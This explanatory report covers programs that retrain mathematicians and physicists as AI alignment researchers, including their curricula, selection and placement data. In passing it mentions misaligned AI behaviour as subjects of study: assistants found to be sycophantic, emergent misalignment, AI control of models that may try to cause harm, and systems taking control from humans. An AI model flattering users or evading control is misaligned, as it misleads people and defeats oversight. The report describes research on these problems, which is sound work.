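# Retraining mathematicians and physicists as AI alignment researchers: programs, outcomes and effects on the field

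## Why alignment research recruits mathematicians and physicists

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the system's outputs score well, and a system can score well for reasons nobody had in mind. Many people in the field worry most about future systems that would pursue a wrong goal skilfully enough to take control from humans.

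The field has been tiny for a worry of that size. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only about 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Few universities taught the subject. Since the 2010s, the field has tried to fill the gap by using reading lists, short courses and fellowships to bring in people trained in other subjects, often mathematics or physics.

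Mathematicians and physicists are only part of the intake, and many entrants are software engineers or computer scientists. Of the 33 people at the fourth round of ARENA, a taught bootcamp, ten had spent more than four years as software engineers at top companies, while four had a qualification at PhD level or above. Programs also rarely publish outcomes by discipline. MATS, a research fellowship, has grouped the alumni who answered one of its surveys by highest degree (40% a bachelor's, 40% a master's, 20% a PhD), which doesn't show what they studied. Most figures on "participants" therefore describe a mixed group in which the share of mathematicians and physicists is unknown.

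### What the work consists of

Alignment work ranges from theory to experiment. Theorists reason about how future systems could behave, and many prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks. Experimenters test existing systems, which takes a lot of programming.

A good example of the theory is a puzzle about self-improvement. Suppose an AI system acts only on what it can prove, and is considering whether to replace itself with a better version. It should first check that the successor will act safely. The successor also relies on proofs, so the system could reason that whatever the successor proves is true, and therefore that any action it proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks that step. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then the system can already prove P. A system that could prove this for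 every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the original system cannot, by this argument, trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent parts of several workshops on it, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

Experimental work is very different. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. All five were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. The team also examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it agreed with the user's views. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* presents the paper among the work of its fellows.

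Theorists and experimentalists spend their working weeks differently. Nonlinear's *What is it like doing AI safety work* collects accounts from ten researchers from about 2022. John Wentworth, a theorist, might spend a whole day on one problem at a whiteboard, explaining the mathematics aloud to a colleague who asks for examples. He estimates that the colleague makes him two to five times as productive. Ethan Perez described experimental projects that began with about a month of reading and brainstorming, followed by one to six months of coding and running experiments, then another month of final runs and writing up. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, and for some experiments had to build the interface through which paid contractors supplied data. Alex Turner, who had done both theory and experiments, coded for about six hours on an experimental day, read for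 one and talked for one or two. He split a theory day evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

Nonlinear warns that the ten people are not a random sample and that those who tried the work and quit are missing. Turner's case is still relevant to mathematicians because he specialized in whiteboard theory before moving toward experiments. 80,000 Hours also reports fewer jobs in theoretical work than in experimental work, especially for people who want to contribute to research without leading it, so someone who enters the field for the theory may well end up writing code.

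### Why the field looked elsewhere

The earliest recruiting sought mathematicians because many of the problems were mathematical. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, argued in the review of 2013 that many of MIRI's open questions could pass as ordinary ones in logic, theoretical computer science or economics, and that a person could work on the Löbian obstacle simply because it is interesting mathematics. But MIRI also wanted mathematicians to adopt its purpose. Muehlhauser thought people who had AI safety in mind made more useful progress, since a mathematician writing for a mathematics journal could work all day on something very close to the real question without helping to answer it.

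The field also had only a few hundred people, too few for recruiters to insist on experience, so they looked for signs of aptitude. For theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether the person could have got into a top-ten doctoral program in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for it. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few employers of junior theorists in 2023, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, practice in proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and long thought about alignment. 80,000 Hours adds that exceptionally talented people have moved into the field from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but this is an adviser's impression of the best cases, with no count of those who tried. According to the same guide, building the skills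 could take several years.

The case for physicists is more recent. Neural networks, the trained systems inside modern AI, have enormous numbers of interacting parts, and physics has tools for studying such systems. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, a call for applicants, offered projects on renormalization (a way of working out which fine details of a system still matter at a larger scale) and on the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how probabilities spread under random motion. The organizers argued that alignment was only now forming its first general theoretical results, and that academics were extremely well placed to help. They were trying to attract applicants, and their argument depends on results that are still to come.

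Finally, the field recruits mathematicians and physicists because it wants new researchers soon. When Iliad (2026), an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, added three fellowship cohorts late in the year, its explanation began "Timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Retraining someone with a physics doctorate takes years less than training a researcher from the start, because they only need to learn the part about AI.

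### The programs, 2012 to 2026

Before 2013 MIRI mostly did public outreach. In November 2012 it brought four researchers together for a week, and they produced the core of a paper on defining truth in probabilistic logic. This result persuaded MIRI to hold five workshops in 2013, for 35 researchers in all. Fifteen had PhDs, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little, which Muehlhauser counted as a weakness.

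MIRI published a list of recommended courses for "math researchers" online in March 2013. Nate Soares, an early user, studied several of the listed textbooks, qualified for a workshop that year, and joined the staff in April 2014. By November he had written the list's replacement, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which MIRI (2014) announced as a guide to the textbooks and papers a newcomer needed. In it, Soares wrote that the institute's research looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". People usually joined the team by attending a workshop or by making progress on an open problem alone and posting the result. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counted 14 local groups, called MIRIx, in which mathematicians and computer scientists studied its agenda together.

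The workshops continued for some years. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists a weekend workshop in March 2017 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, their goals and how they reason about themselves. But by March 2019 a note at the top of Soares's guide directed people with software backgrounds to engineering jobs at MIRI, and another in June 2022 referred newcomers to other resources.

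In the late 2010s, alignment research needed more people but had too few researchers to mentor those who applied, which Andrew Critch, a researcher at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, called a chicken-and-egg problem. He was getting so many emails from mathematics PhD students that he published his advice. He told them to read a short article on existential risk and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then three to ten technical papers from the center's bibliography. After that, they should either publish anything at a leading AI conference or write up their own technical ideas for controlling a superintelligent system. If their writing impressed a research group, they should then ask to visit. This advice left students to do the early work on their own and bear the risk that it led nowhere.

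Later programs took on some of that burden. AI Safety Camp, which has run at least ten editions, serves people outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In its 2026 edition, volunteers with some research experience proposed projects and picked their own teams. MATS has paired 631 researchers with mentors since late 2021, and in 2026 it added its first autumn cohort, moving to three cohorts a year. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches the engineering side of alignment research and scheduled its ninth round for October 2026.

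The programs aimed specifically at mathematicians and physicists came last. Iliad says it began with a conference in the summer of 2024. In January and February 2026 it ran a pilot residency with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence). It then split the idea into a taught Intensive and a mentored Fellowship, according to its *Announcement*. The residency had sought PhD students, postdocs and their equivalents who could leave with a fundable research proposal, but the Intensive was open to people with less training. Iliad took 16 of 40 applicants for the first Intensive, in April, and one of its organizers told an inquirer with two calculus courses, a probability course and some self-taught algebra and analysis that this would probably have been enough. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad said it would still select by "estimated mathematical strength" for everything it ran that autumn.

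| Program | Length | Format | Intended entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's guide for MIRI | Self-paced | Textbooks and papers, read alone or in a group | Students, and professionals from other fields |
| MIRI workshops, 2013 | One week; the first lasted three | Group work on open problems, in person | People able to do research in mathematics |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Three months | Online teams on chosen projects | Team members; leaders need some research experience |
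| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension | Mentored research in Berkeley or London | Technical researchers, with or without machine learning experience; policy professionals |
| ARENA | Four to five weeks | Full-time coding exercises in pairs, London | Good Python programmers who know some linear algebra, calculus and probability |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency, 2026 | Six weeks | Mentored work toward a research proposal | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science |
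| Iliad Intensive | Three to four weeks | Lectures, mathematical exercises, some coding | People with degrees in those same subjects |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | Mentored research in applied mathematics | Strong mathematicians |

People with an established research record can apply for longer positions. Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) has advertised two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpreting neural networks. The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, lasts 6 to 24 months and has a track for academics redirecting their work from adjacent fields.

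### From reading list to post

Together, the programs form a funnel that starts with reading and continues through a course, a bootcamp and a fellowship to a job. Reading is free, and people leave at this stage when they find the arguments unconvincing or the problems boring. A course takes up evenings or weekends. TARA, for example, teaches ARENA's curriculum in Asian and Australasian cities on 14 Saturdays, and anyone with a thesis or a demanding job can fall behind. A bootcamp requires a month away from home. ARENA covers travel, food and housing but pays no stipend, so participants with rent to pay or a family to support may have to stop at this stage.

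For its summer 2026 cohort, the MATS fellowship had about 2,200 applicants across all its tracks, passed some 600 to individual mentors and made around 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants. Finding a job afterward is also difficult, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because the field lacks managers to supervise new people. Not everyone goes through every stage. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics from Aachen, went through the mentoring program SPAR and then MATS before taking a job outside physics at MIRI, where he studies how to verify agreements on AI development.

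*Attrition* in such programs is the loss of people at any step, whether they fail to finish, fail to find a post or leave the field later. In the second half of 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications to its workshops and judged 60 applicants promising, but only 23 of those 60 attended that year. The other 37 count as attrition at that step, though perhaps only temporarily.

*Placement* means a participant's later work in AI safety. Placement rates depend on which positions count and how soon participants must get them. TARA (2026) reports that 9 of 15 tracked graduates from 2025 had secured "a fellowship or AI safety role" within a year. A graduate who entered a fellowship would count as placed, even though a fellowship is only the next stage of training.

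*Response bias* arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Suppose a course had 25 graduates and 15 answered its survey, 9 of whom had posts. The reported rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other ten had a post, to 76%, if all of them did. Successful people have more reason to reply, so the true rate is more likely to be in the lower part of that range. MATS's analysts make the same point about a 2025 survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, and treat its results as an upper bound on the fellowship's effect.

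A participant's *counterfactual* is what they would have done without the program. Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022, has said he would have taught himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of decisions under uncertainty, because he liked mathematics. He believes he learned alignment more than three times as fast at MATS, but that figure is a guess because he could not observe how fast he would have learned without the program.

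### Choosing people and changing them

A program can fill the field's posts in two quite different ways. It can find people who were going to succeed anyway, which is a selection effect, or it can make people succeed who otherwise would not have, which is a training effect. Both produce impressive alumni. The difference in placement between admitted and rejected applicants mixes them:

difference = (admitted, with the program − admitted, without it) + (admitted, without it − rejected, without it)

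The difference in outcomes between admitted and rejected applicants combines a training effect and a selection effect. Suppose 70% of admitted applicants and 40% of rejected ones find posts, and 60% of the admitted group would have found posts without the program. Of the 30-point difference, 10 points are then due to training and 20 to selection. In practice, nobody observes the 60% figure, because it describes what would have happened if the admitted applicants had not attended.

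Even for Soares alone, it is hard to tell how much the list of textbooks mattered. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended a workshop in 2013 before studying them, but someone who quickly works through several university mathematics textbooks on his own might have found another way into the field.

Selecting fellows is useful even if the fellowship teaches them nothing, because it gives employers with hundreds of applications a shortlist. In the 2025 survey, alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skills (32 mentions) about as often as with a stronger résumé (30), and 21 named a mentor's reference. A stronger résumé can change where one person works, but it adds less to the field if the job would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate.

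The clean way to separate a program's effect from its selection of promising applicants is to admit some applicants of about equal promise by lottery and compare them with the rest some years later. A less demanding method compares people just above the admission line with people just below it, which requires the program to keep track of applicants it rejected. Without either comparison, a figure such as MATS's 75% of alumni now working in alignment, transparency and security shows where former fellows work, but not how many work there because of the fellowship.

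## What the curricula teach

A syllabus is useful evidence of what its author thinks newcomers lack, since few people would spend a week of a five-week course on things the participants already know. It is weaker evidence of what newcomers actually lack, because teachers also teach what they know. The theorist John Wentworth, for example, admits that his *Study Guide* largely reflects his own path into the field.

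The intended students differ too. Only Iliad wrote its course specifically for people from mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science, so its syllabus is the most direct evidence of what they are taught. ARENA's syllabus and Soares's guide are for a wider audience that includes them.

### Two reading lists for theorists

Soares's guide for MIRI started with set theory, computability and logic, and probability. It often listed the exact chapters to read, such as the first eighteen of a set theory textbook and the first four of one on computability. The reader then picked one research topic to study in depth, such as decision theory or corrigibility, the problem of building a system that cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility was so new that Soares thought a paper or two would bring a reader up to date. He suggested that seasoned mathematicians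 skip the guide and go straight to MIRI's publications.

For example, one problem in the guide concerns an AI system that is supposed to value only diamonds and that models the world as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The task is to determine how much diamond a given Turing machine contains. The programmers can describe diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain way, but the system's model may have nothing labeled "atom". Solving the problem requires a rule that connects the two descriptions and still works when the system replaces its model with a better one.

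The guide includes little programming. MIRI was looking for solutions that could use unbounded computing power, hoping these would show what a practical design would need. Soares listed linear algebra, topology and category theory as useful but not necessary for understanding the research. ARENA and Iliad now expect everyone to know linear algebra, because the calculations inside a neural network are mostly matrix multiplications. In 2014, MIRI's theorists were studying idealized reasoners, for which logic mattered more.

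Wentworth asks for much more. He argues that if the tools of alignment research were good enough, its main problems would already be solved, so researchers need tools from elsewhere. He recommends breadth because a first course in a subject gives most of the benefit, since afterward the student at least knows what to look up. His list starts with programming in several languages, mechanics, differential equations, convex optimization (finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function) and microeconomics, followed by an imaginary "major" in alignment that includes information theory, game theory, biology and statistical mechanics. He suggests that readers keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them. For economics, he suggests an exercise in which N economists meet, each with a basket of goods and a utility function (a numerical measure of what that person wants),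 and the student computes who ends up with which goods.

Physicists start this list well ahead of pure mathematicians. Wentworth calls skipping statistical mechanics probably his biggest mistake as an undergraduate, and he recalls that learning differential equations let him model most things, at least in principle. But he considers the core course in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, "mostly-useless in practice" except for learning to write proofs. One reader objected that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the foundations of modern mathematics and matter even for applied work. Another thought that nobody could cover the whole list in a reasonable time and that a newcomer would do better to find a mentor. Wentworth had already written that nobody needs all of it, since each subject adds something by itself. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't tell readers when to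 stop studying and start research.

Reading lists also leave the choice of material to the reader. Soares told people to skip what they already knew and to drop topics that bored them. One self-taught student, in *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research*, described picking whatever mathematics sounded interesting from the two lists. Two people who followed the MIRI guide may therefore have learned quite different things.

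Nanda and Smith think newcomers need less preparation for mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering the computations inside a trained neural network. Their list of prerequisites is short, and they believe people "wildly overestimate" the core skills required. They disagree with Wentworth partly because they had different work in mind. Someone examining an existing network can start with linear algebra and some code, while Wentworth was preparing people for problems where nobody knows which tools will help.

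### ARENA, week by week

For its ninth round, ARENA planned about eight hours of preparation covering some linear algebra and PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. At the start of the course, participants spend most days programming in pairs, with teaching assistants available to help.

The optional first week covers neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple functions, and the numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. Backpropagation calculates which way to change them by applying the chain rule from calculus backward through the network. A mathematics graduate should find these ideas easy, but may be new to writing them in PyTorch, finding training settings that work and tracking versions of the code.

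Even highly educated participants take the fundamentals week. In the eighth round, in May and June 2026, twelve of the 26 people who finished held or were pursuing doctorates, and the fields represented included particle physics, neuroscience and epidemiology. ARENA reported that only two people skipped the week. Some of the others may not have needed the material, because ARENA recommends the week even to people who already know it.

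The second week is about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Participants build a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and then learn methods for studying what happens inside such a model. One exercise reproduces a well-known result about sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Participants replace some of the network's internal values with values it computed for a different sentence and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the replaced values probably helped produce the original answer.

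Several participants in the eighth round found this week's pace too intense, and some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. ARENA also expanded the week after the seventh round, in early 2026, adding five sets of exercises on alignment science, each designed to take one or two days. One is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do something bad in a narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. The five sets alone would fill at least a week, so the published curriculum contains more than any participant learns in a month.

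The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Participants start with small artificial environments and move on to the methods that developers use on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. A newer method bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

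In the fourth week, participants learn to evaluate models. They write a multiple-choice test and run it on current models using software from the UK AI Security Institute, then build agents, which are language models that can take actions over several steps. They can also study AI control, which covers how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. This week was added after the summer of 2023, when ARENA ran for six weeks and taught training at scale but had no separate part on evaluations.

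Some participants in the eighth round wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to choose a baseline and how to judge statistical significance. A small example shows why they might need it. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 75. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100) ≈ 0.063,

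or about 6 percentage points. The 5-point gap could easily be luck. An experimental physicist has probably done many calculations like this, while a pure mathematician may know the theory and never have used it on data. ARENA doesn't say which participants asked for help.

In the last week, participants do a research project, often reproducing a published result and trying to extend it. They have to choose the question themselves, unlike in the earlier exercises. They also hear career talks and plan their next steps, so the time for research is short. Several people who wanted a longer course suggested giving the extra time to projects.

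### Iliad's clusters and days

In May, Iliad published the materials from its April 2026 Intensive, including lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. About 20 people contributed to the materials, which are organized into five clusters of one-day modules.

| Cluster | Days | Subjects |
|---|---:|---|
| Alignment | 3 | The alignment problem; how AI companies try to align models; learning what people want from their behavior |
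| Learning | 5 | Principles of learning; puzzles about deep learning; singular learning theory; how networks change during training; tracing a model's behavior to its training data |
| Abstractions, representations and interpretability | 4 | Machine learning engineering; mechanistic interpretability; computational mechanics; whether different minds form the same concepts |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; idealized agents; agent foundations; world models |
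| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | What researchers can and cannot prove about the safety of AI systems |

Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, studies the internal states needed to predict a process optimally. Few people will have studied either subject as undergraduates, but both build on mathematics that many of Iliad's students know.

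The stated prerequisites are linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory, some theoretical computer science and deep learning. Iliad also values mathematical maturity and recommends some reading on why AI could be dangerous. The organizer's reply to the applicant with two calculus courses suggests that students with gaps could still get in.

The April timetable had 20 modules, including an extra day on the alignment field. Classes ran from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. five days a week, with lunch and afternoon breaks. Iliad counts about 6.5 hours of learning a day, which it considers close to the limit of most people's concentration. That makes about 130 hours over four weeks. The organizers mixed lectures with reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding, and thought the students liked the variety.

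Iliad spends one day on machine learning engineering. In the morning, students split into two groups by experience and learn to train networks in PyTorch, rent computing power and keep records of their experiments. In the afternoon, they study language models and build some of their parts step by step. ARENA spends a week or more on much of the same material. Some of Iliad's other days also include coding, but Iliad told applicants to expect "more math and less coding" than at ARENA.

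The course is broad, so it covers each subject only briefly. Iliad describes its day on the principles of learning as a lightning tour, and 6.5 hours is too short to prepare anyone to do research in singular learning theory. But a student can find out which subject is worth another six months of study, and a mathematician choosing between several unfamiliar theories may need that more than depth in one. Participants in April generally liked the course and recommended it, but they found the quality of teaching uneven, and some were not convinced by the choice of topics.

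### One method, as a proof and as a program

On Iliad's reinforcement learning day, students choose between theoretical problems and ARENA's introductory coding exercises. Both cover the same basic method, so they are useful for comparing the skills mathematicians and physicists already have with those they need to learn.

The method estimates how good it is for an agent to be in each situation, or *state*. For example, an environment might have two states, A and B. Leaving A earns a reward of 2 and leads to B. Leaving B earns nothing and leads back to A. The agent goes back and forth forever, so the rewards would add up to infinity. To keep the total finite, theorists multiply each reward by a factor of γ, the *discount*, for every step of delay, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 two steps from now counts as 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62. The *value* of a state is the expected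 total of discounted future rewards from there.

Quarel (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun*, a set of lecture slides for ARENA, derives the equation that these values satisfy. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. The Bellman update turns this equation into a procedure. It takes any guess V at the values and produces a new guess TV:

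(TV)(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

Here r(s) is the expected reward on leaving state s, P(s′|s) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Both r and P depend on how the agent chooses its actions, which stays fixed for now.

The example in *Policy Evaluation (Prediction)*, a set of teaching notes, starts with a guess that states A and B are both worth 0. The first update gives 2 for A and 0 for B, the second gives 2 and 1.8, and the third gives 3.62 and 1.8. With further updates, the values approach 10.53 for A and 9.47 for B.

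A theorist wants to know whether this always works. Take two different guesses, V and W, and apply the update to both. The rewards cancel, which leaves

|(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s) (V(s′) − W(s′))| ≤ γ × (largest gap between V and W).

The inequality holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the gaps, which can't be larger than the largest gap. Each update therefore shrinks the distance between the two guesses to at most γ times what it was. Mathematicians call a function with this property a *contraction*.

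The update leaves the true values unchanged, so if γ is 0.9, each update shrinks the largest error in the guess V by at least 10%. If that error starts at 10, it is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n updates. This bound is about 0.108 after 43 updates and about 0.097 after 44, so 44 updates are enough to bring the error below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives 459 updates, because rewards far in the future matter much more.

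The same inequality implies that there is only one right answer. If the update left two sets of values unchanged, the gap between them would be at most 0.9 times itself, so it would have to be zero. A point that a function leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, advises people entering agent foundations to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. The 2019 note on Soares's guide recommends his exercises. The theorem on contractions is a standard result in analysis. Wentworth recommends skipping the core analysis course, but a student could also learn the theorem elsewhere.

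Students can also find the true values with linear algebra. A university exercise in *5. Excercise Sheet*, by Döring, Ferdinand and Klein, has them write the equation for these values in matrix form as V = r + γPV. Rearranging gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can find all the values at once.

Finding the best rule for choosing actions is harder, because 10 states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ possible fixed rules, more than a million. In policy iteration, the agent avoids trying them all by computing the values for its current rule, switching to the action that looks best in each state, and repeating. As Quarel notes, this reaches the best rule after finitely many rounds. Iliad's theory students prove that it does and how fast, while the coding students program the method for an agent moving around a small grid.

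On a small grid the program is short, and the proof still applies to it. The problem is harder when the program isn't given the probabilities. It then has to try an action and adjust its estimate by a fraction of the difference between that estimate and the result. Each adjustment depends partly on chance, so two runs of the same program can give different results. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so programmers use a neural network to estimate the values. Changing the network's parameters to correct one state changes the estimates for many others, and the contraction proof no longer guarantees that the errors shrink.

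Bugs can be difficult to spot as well. One of Quarel's examples is a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step, and the attempt ends when the pole tips too far. A correct program counts no rewards after an attempt ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a state in which the pole is certain to fall on the next step is then worth 1, and one in which the agent can keep the pole up for a long time is worth almost 10.

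If the programmer forgets this rule, the program treats the start of the next attempt as the next step of the old one, and every step earns 1 forever. The value V of every state then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10, even when the pole is about to fall. Balancing the pole earns the agent nothing extra. The program still runs without an error message, and if the values are stored in a table, the estimates still converge as the theorem guarantees, but to the correct values for a task that never ends. To find the mistake, the programmer has to notice that identical values make no sense and know where to look.

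This takes time to learn. *DLC T6 RL*, one person's notes on working alone through a reinforcement learning unit, records about 40 hours of work, the first 15 on ARENA's exercises. The learner relied on a guide to debugging reinforcement learning and another that lists 37 implementation details of a single algorithm. University courses teach some of this too. *Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuge, 2025) has students program several methods and interpret plots of how training went.

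Students also have to decide what to test. Quarel's slides include a second version of the cart task, in which the agent should spin the pole as fast as possible without leaving the track, and the reward is left as three question marks. The reward should presumably increase with speed, but students still have to choose how large the penalty for leaving the track should be. If the agent does badly, they have to work out whether the cause is the reward, a bug or an unlucky run. They can usually find out by changing one thing at a time and repeating each run, though this takes more computing time.

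### What a degree already supplies

The table below compares the syllabuses with what mathematics and physics degrees usually contain. None of these programs reports entry skills by degree subject, so the middle columns are based on judgment about typical graduates, and many individuals will differ.

| Skill | Mathematics degree | Physics degree | What newcomers may still need |
|---|---|---|---|
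| Linear algebra and calculus | Yes | Yes | Practice recognizing them in code |
| Writing proofs | Yes | Some | More practice, for physicists entering theory |
| Probability and statistics | Often more theory than data | Usually includes measurement error | Baselines and significance tests for AI evaluations |
| Modeling an unfamiliar system | Depends on the courses taken | Yes | Experience with neural networks |
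| Programming | Varies | Often, for simulation or data analysis | PyTorch, version control and rented computing power |
| Training and debugging neural networks | Rarely | Rarely | Weeks of practice |
| Choosing a research question | Mostly at doctoral level | Mostly at doctoral level | Knowledge of which questions matter for alignment |
| Arguments about AI risk | Rarely | Rarely | Reading and discussion |

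Both groups most lack engineering skills, and how much this matters depends on the job. A theorist might manage with Iliad's single day of engineering and some practice afterward, but someone who wants to run experiments needs training closer to ARENA's. A computational physicist who already writes simulations should find the change easier than an algebraist who has never programmed, though both count as "quantitative" applicants.

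AI coding tools may change this. Agentic coding, in which an AI agent writes and runs much of the program, was among the additions ARENA's eighth cohort requested most often. An agent can write the Bellman update in seconds, so knowing PyTorch by heart is probably less useful than it was in 2023. Someone still has to notice if the program gives a value of 10 to a pole that is about to fall, and that may be harder for people who have never built such a program. If so, it would be useful for the bootcamp to spend some time on exercises in finding faults in agent-written code.

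Neither degree gives much practice in judging whether mathematics fits the AI systems it is supposed to describe. Soares's readers learn John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that any agent whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. Iliad's materials included a stronger argument, that any agent that reliably avoids being exploited must behave this way. One reader of Iliad's announcement objected, citing an earlier post against such arguments. Another agreed with the objection but thought the rules fit many real tasks anyway, since a company that wants more profit can rank any two outcomes. A good mathematics student can check the theorem in an afternoon, but to judge whether a future AI system will obey its rules, the student also needs to know how developers train such systems and what people will ask them to do.

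## What selection records say about which skills count

If mathematicians and physicists mostly lack engineering skills, a program that values engineering should turn many of them away. The most detailed evidence comes from 31 short reports in which the MATS fellowship analyzed applications for its summer 2026 cohort and records from earlier cohorts (MATS, 2026).

The analysis, dated May 10, 2026, almost certainly comes from inside MATS, although it names no author and isn't on MATS's website. It uses applicants' test scores, mentors' rankings of applicants and mentors' ratings of fellows, which an outsider is unlikely to have. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* credits Sanyu with re-running part of the scoring, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs its application process. The notes on method also mention an instruction file for Anthropic's coding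 agent, so an AI system probably did some of the work. That might explain why the written summaries sometimes contradict the tables next to them. Where they do, the figures below follow the tables.

MATS didn't break down its results by degree subject. It gave each applicant a mathematics score, but a computer scientist can score well on mathematics too. The results are therefore evidence about mathematical skill in a mixed group of applicants, and only indirect evidence of how mathematicians and physicists fared.

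### How MATS scored applicants

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, of whom 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. A language model then graded their materials in more detail. On the empirical track, which covers experimental work, MATS used these scores to choose about 600 people for mentors to review. Across all tracks, mentors ranked 189 applicants they were willing to take, and MATS made 126 offers. The largest cut came between the first screen and mentor review, so the scoring formula strongly affected who advanced.

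For the empirical track, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1.0 for research experience directly related to the projects the applicant wanted to join, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Mathematics made up 7% (0.35 × 0.20) of the total weight, compared with 17.5% for machine learning engineering. According to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the staff chose these weights by judgment.

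An invented example shows how the formula would score a physicist. It uses a ten-point scale because that is easier to follow than MATS's real scale of 0 to 4. The last row uses different weights, which MATS later fitted to mentors' actual choices.

| | Physicist | Engineer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research skills | 8 | 6 |
| Relevance of that research | 0.60 (distant) | 1.0 (direct) |
| Machine learning engineering | 3 | 8 |
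| Software engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 6 | 6 |
| **Score with MATS's weights** | **4.88** | **6.49** |
| **Score with fitted weights** | **5.72** | **6.06** |

With MATS's weights, the physicist's technical execution is 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 9 = 4.5, and the engineer's is 7.4. The total scores are

physicist: 0.50 × 8 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 4.5 + 0.15 × 6 ≈ 4.88

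engineer: 0.50 × 6 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 7.4 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.49

The physicist loses about one point for weaker engineering, but stronger research skills would make up for that if the research were relevant. The discount for distant research takes off another 1.6 points, which is nearly the whole gap between the physicist and the engineer. With directly relevant research and the same engineering skills, the physicist would score 6.48, almost level with the engineer.

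### What mentors chose

MATS fitted the weights using logistic regression, which finds the combination of scores that best separates the applicants mentors ranked from those they didn't. The data covered 480 late-stage applicants on the empirical track, including 65 whom at least one mentor had ranked.

| Score | MATS's weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research skills × relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 |
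| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

The weight on mathematics more than triples, while MATS set the weight on machine learning engineering to zero because its fitted coefficient was slightly negative. The physicist in the example is now only 0.34 points behind the engineer. With adjacent research experience, the physicist would score 6.86 and pass the engineer. With MATS's own weights, the same change would raise the physicist's score only to 5.88, still below the engineer's.

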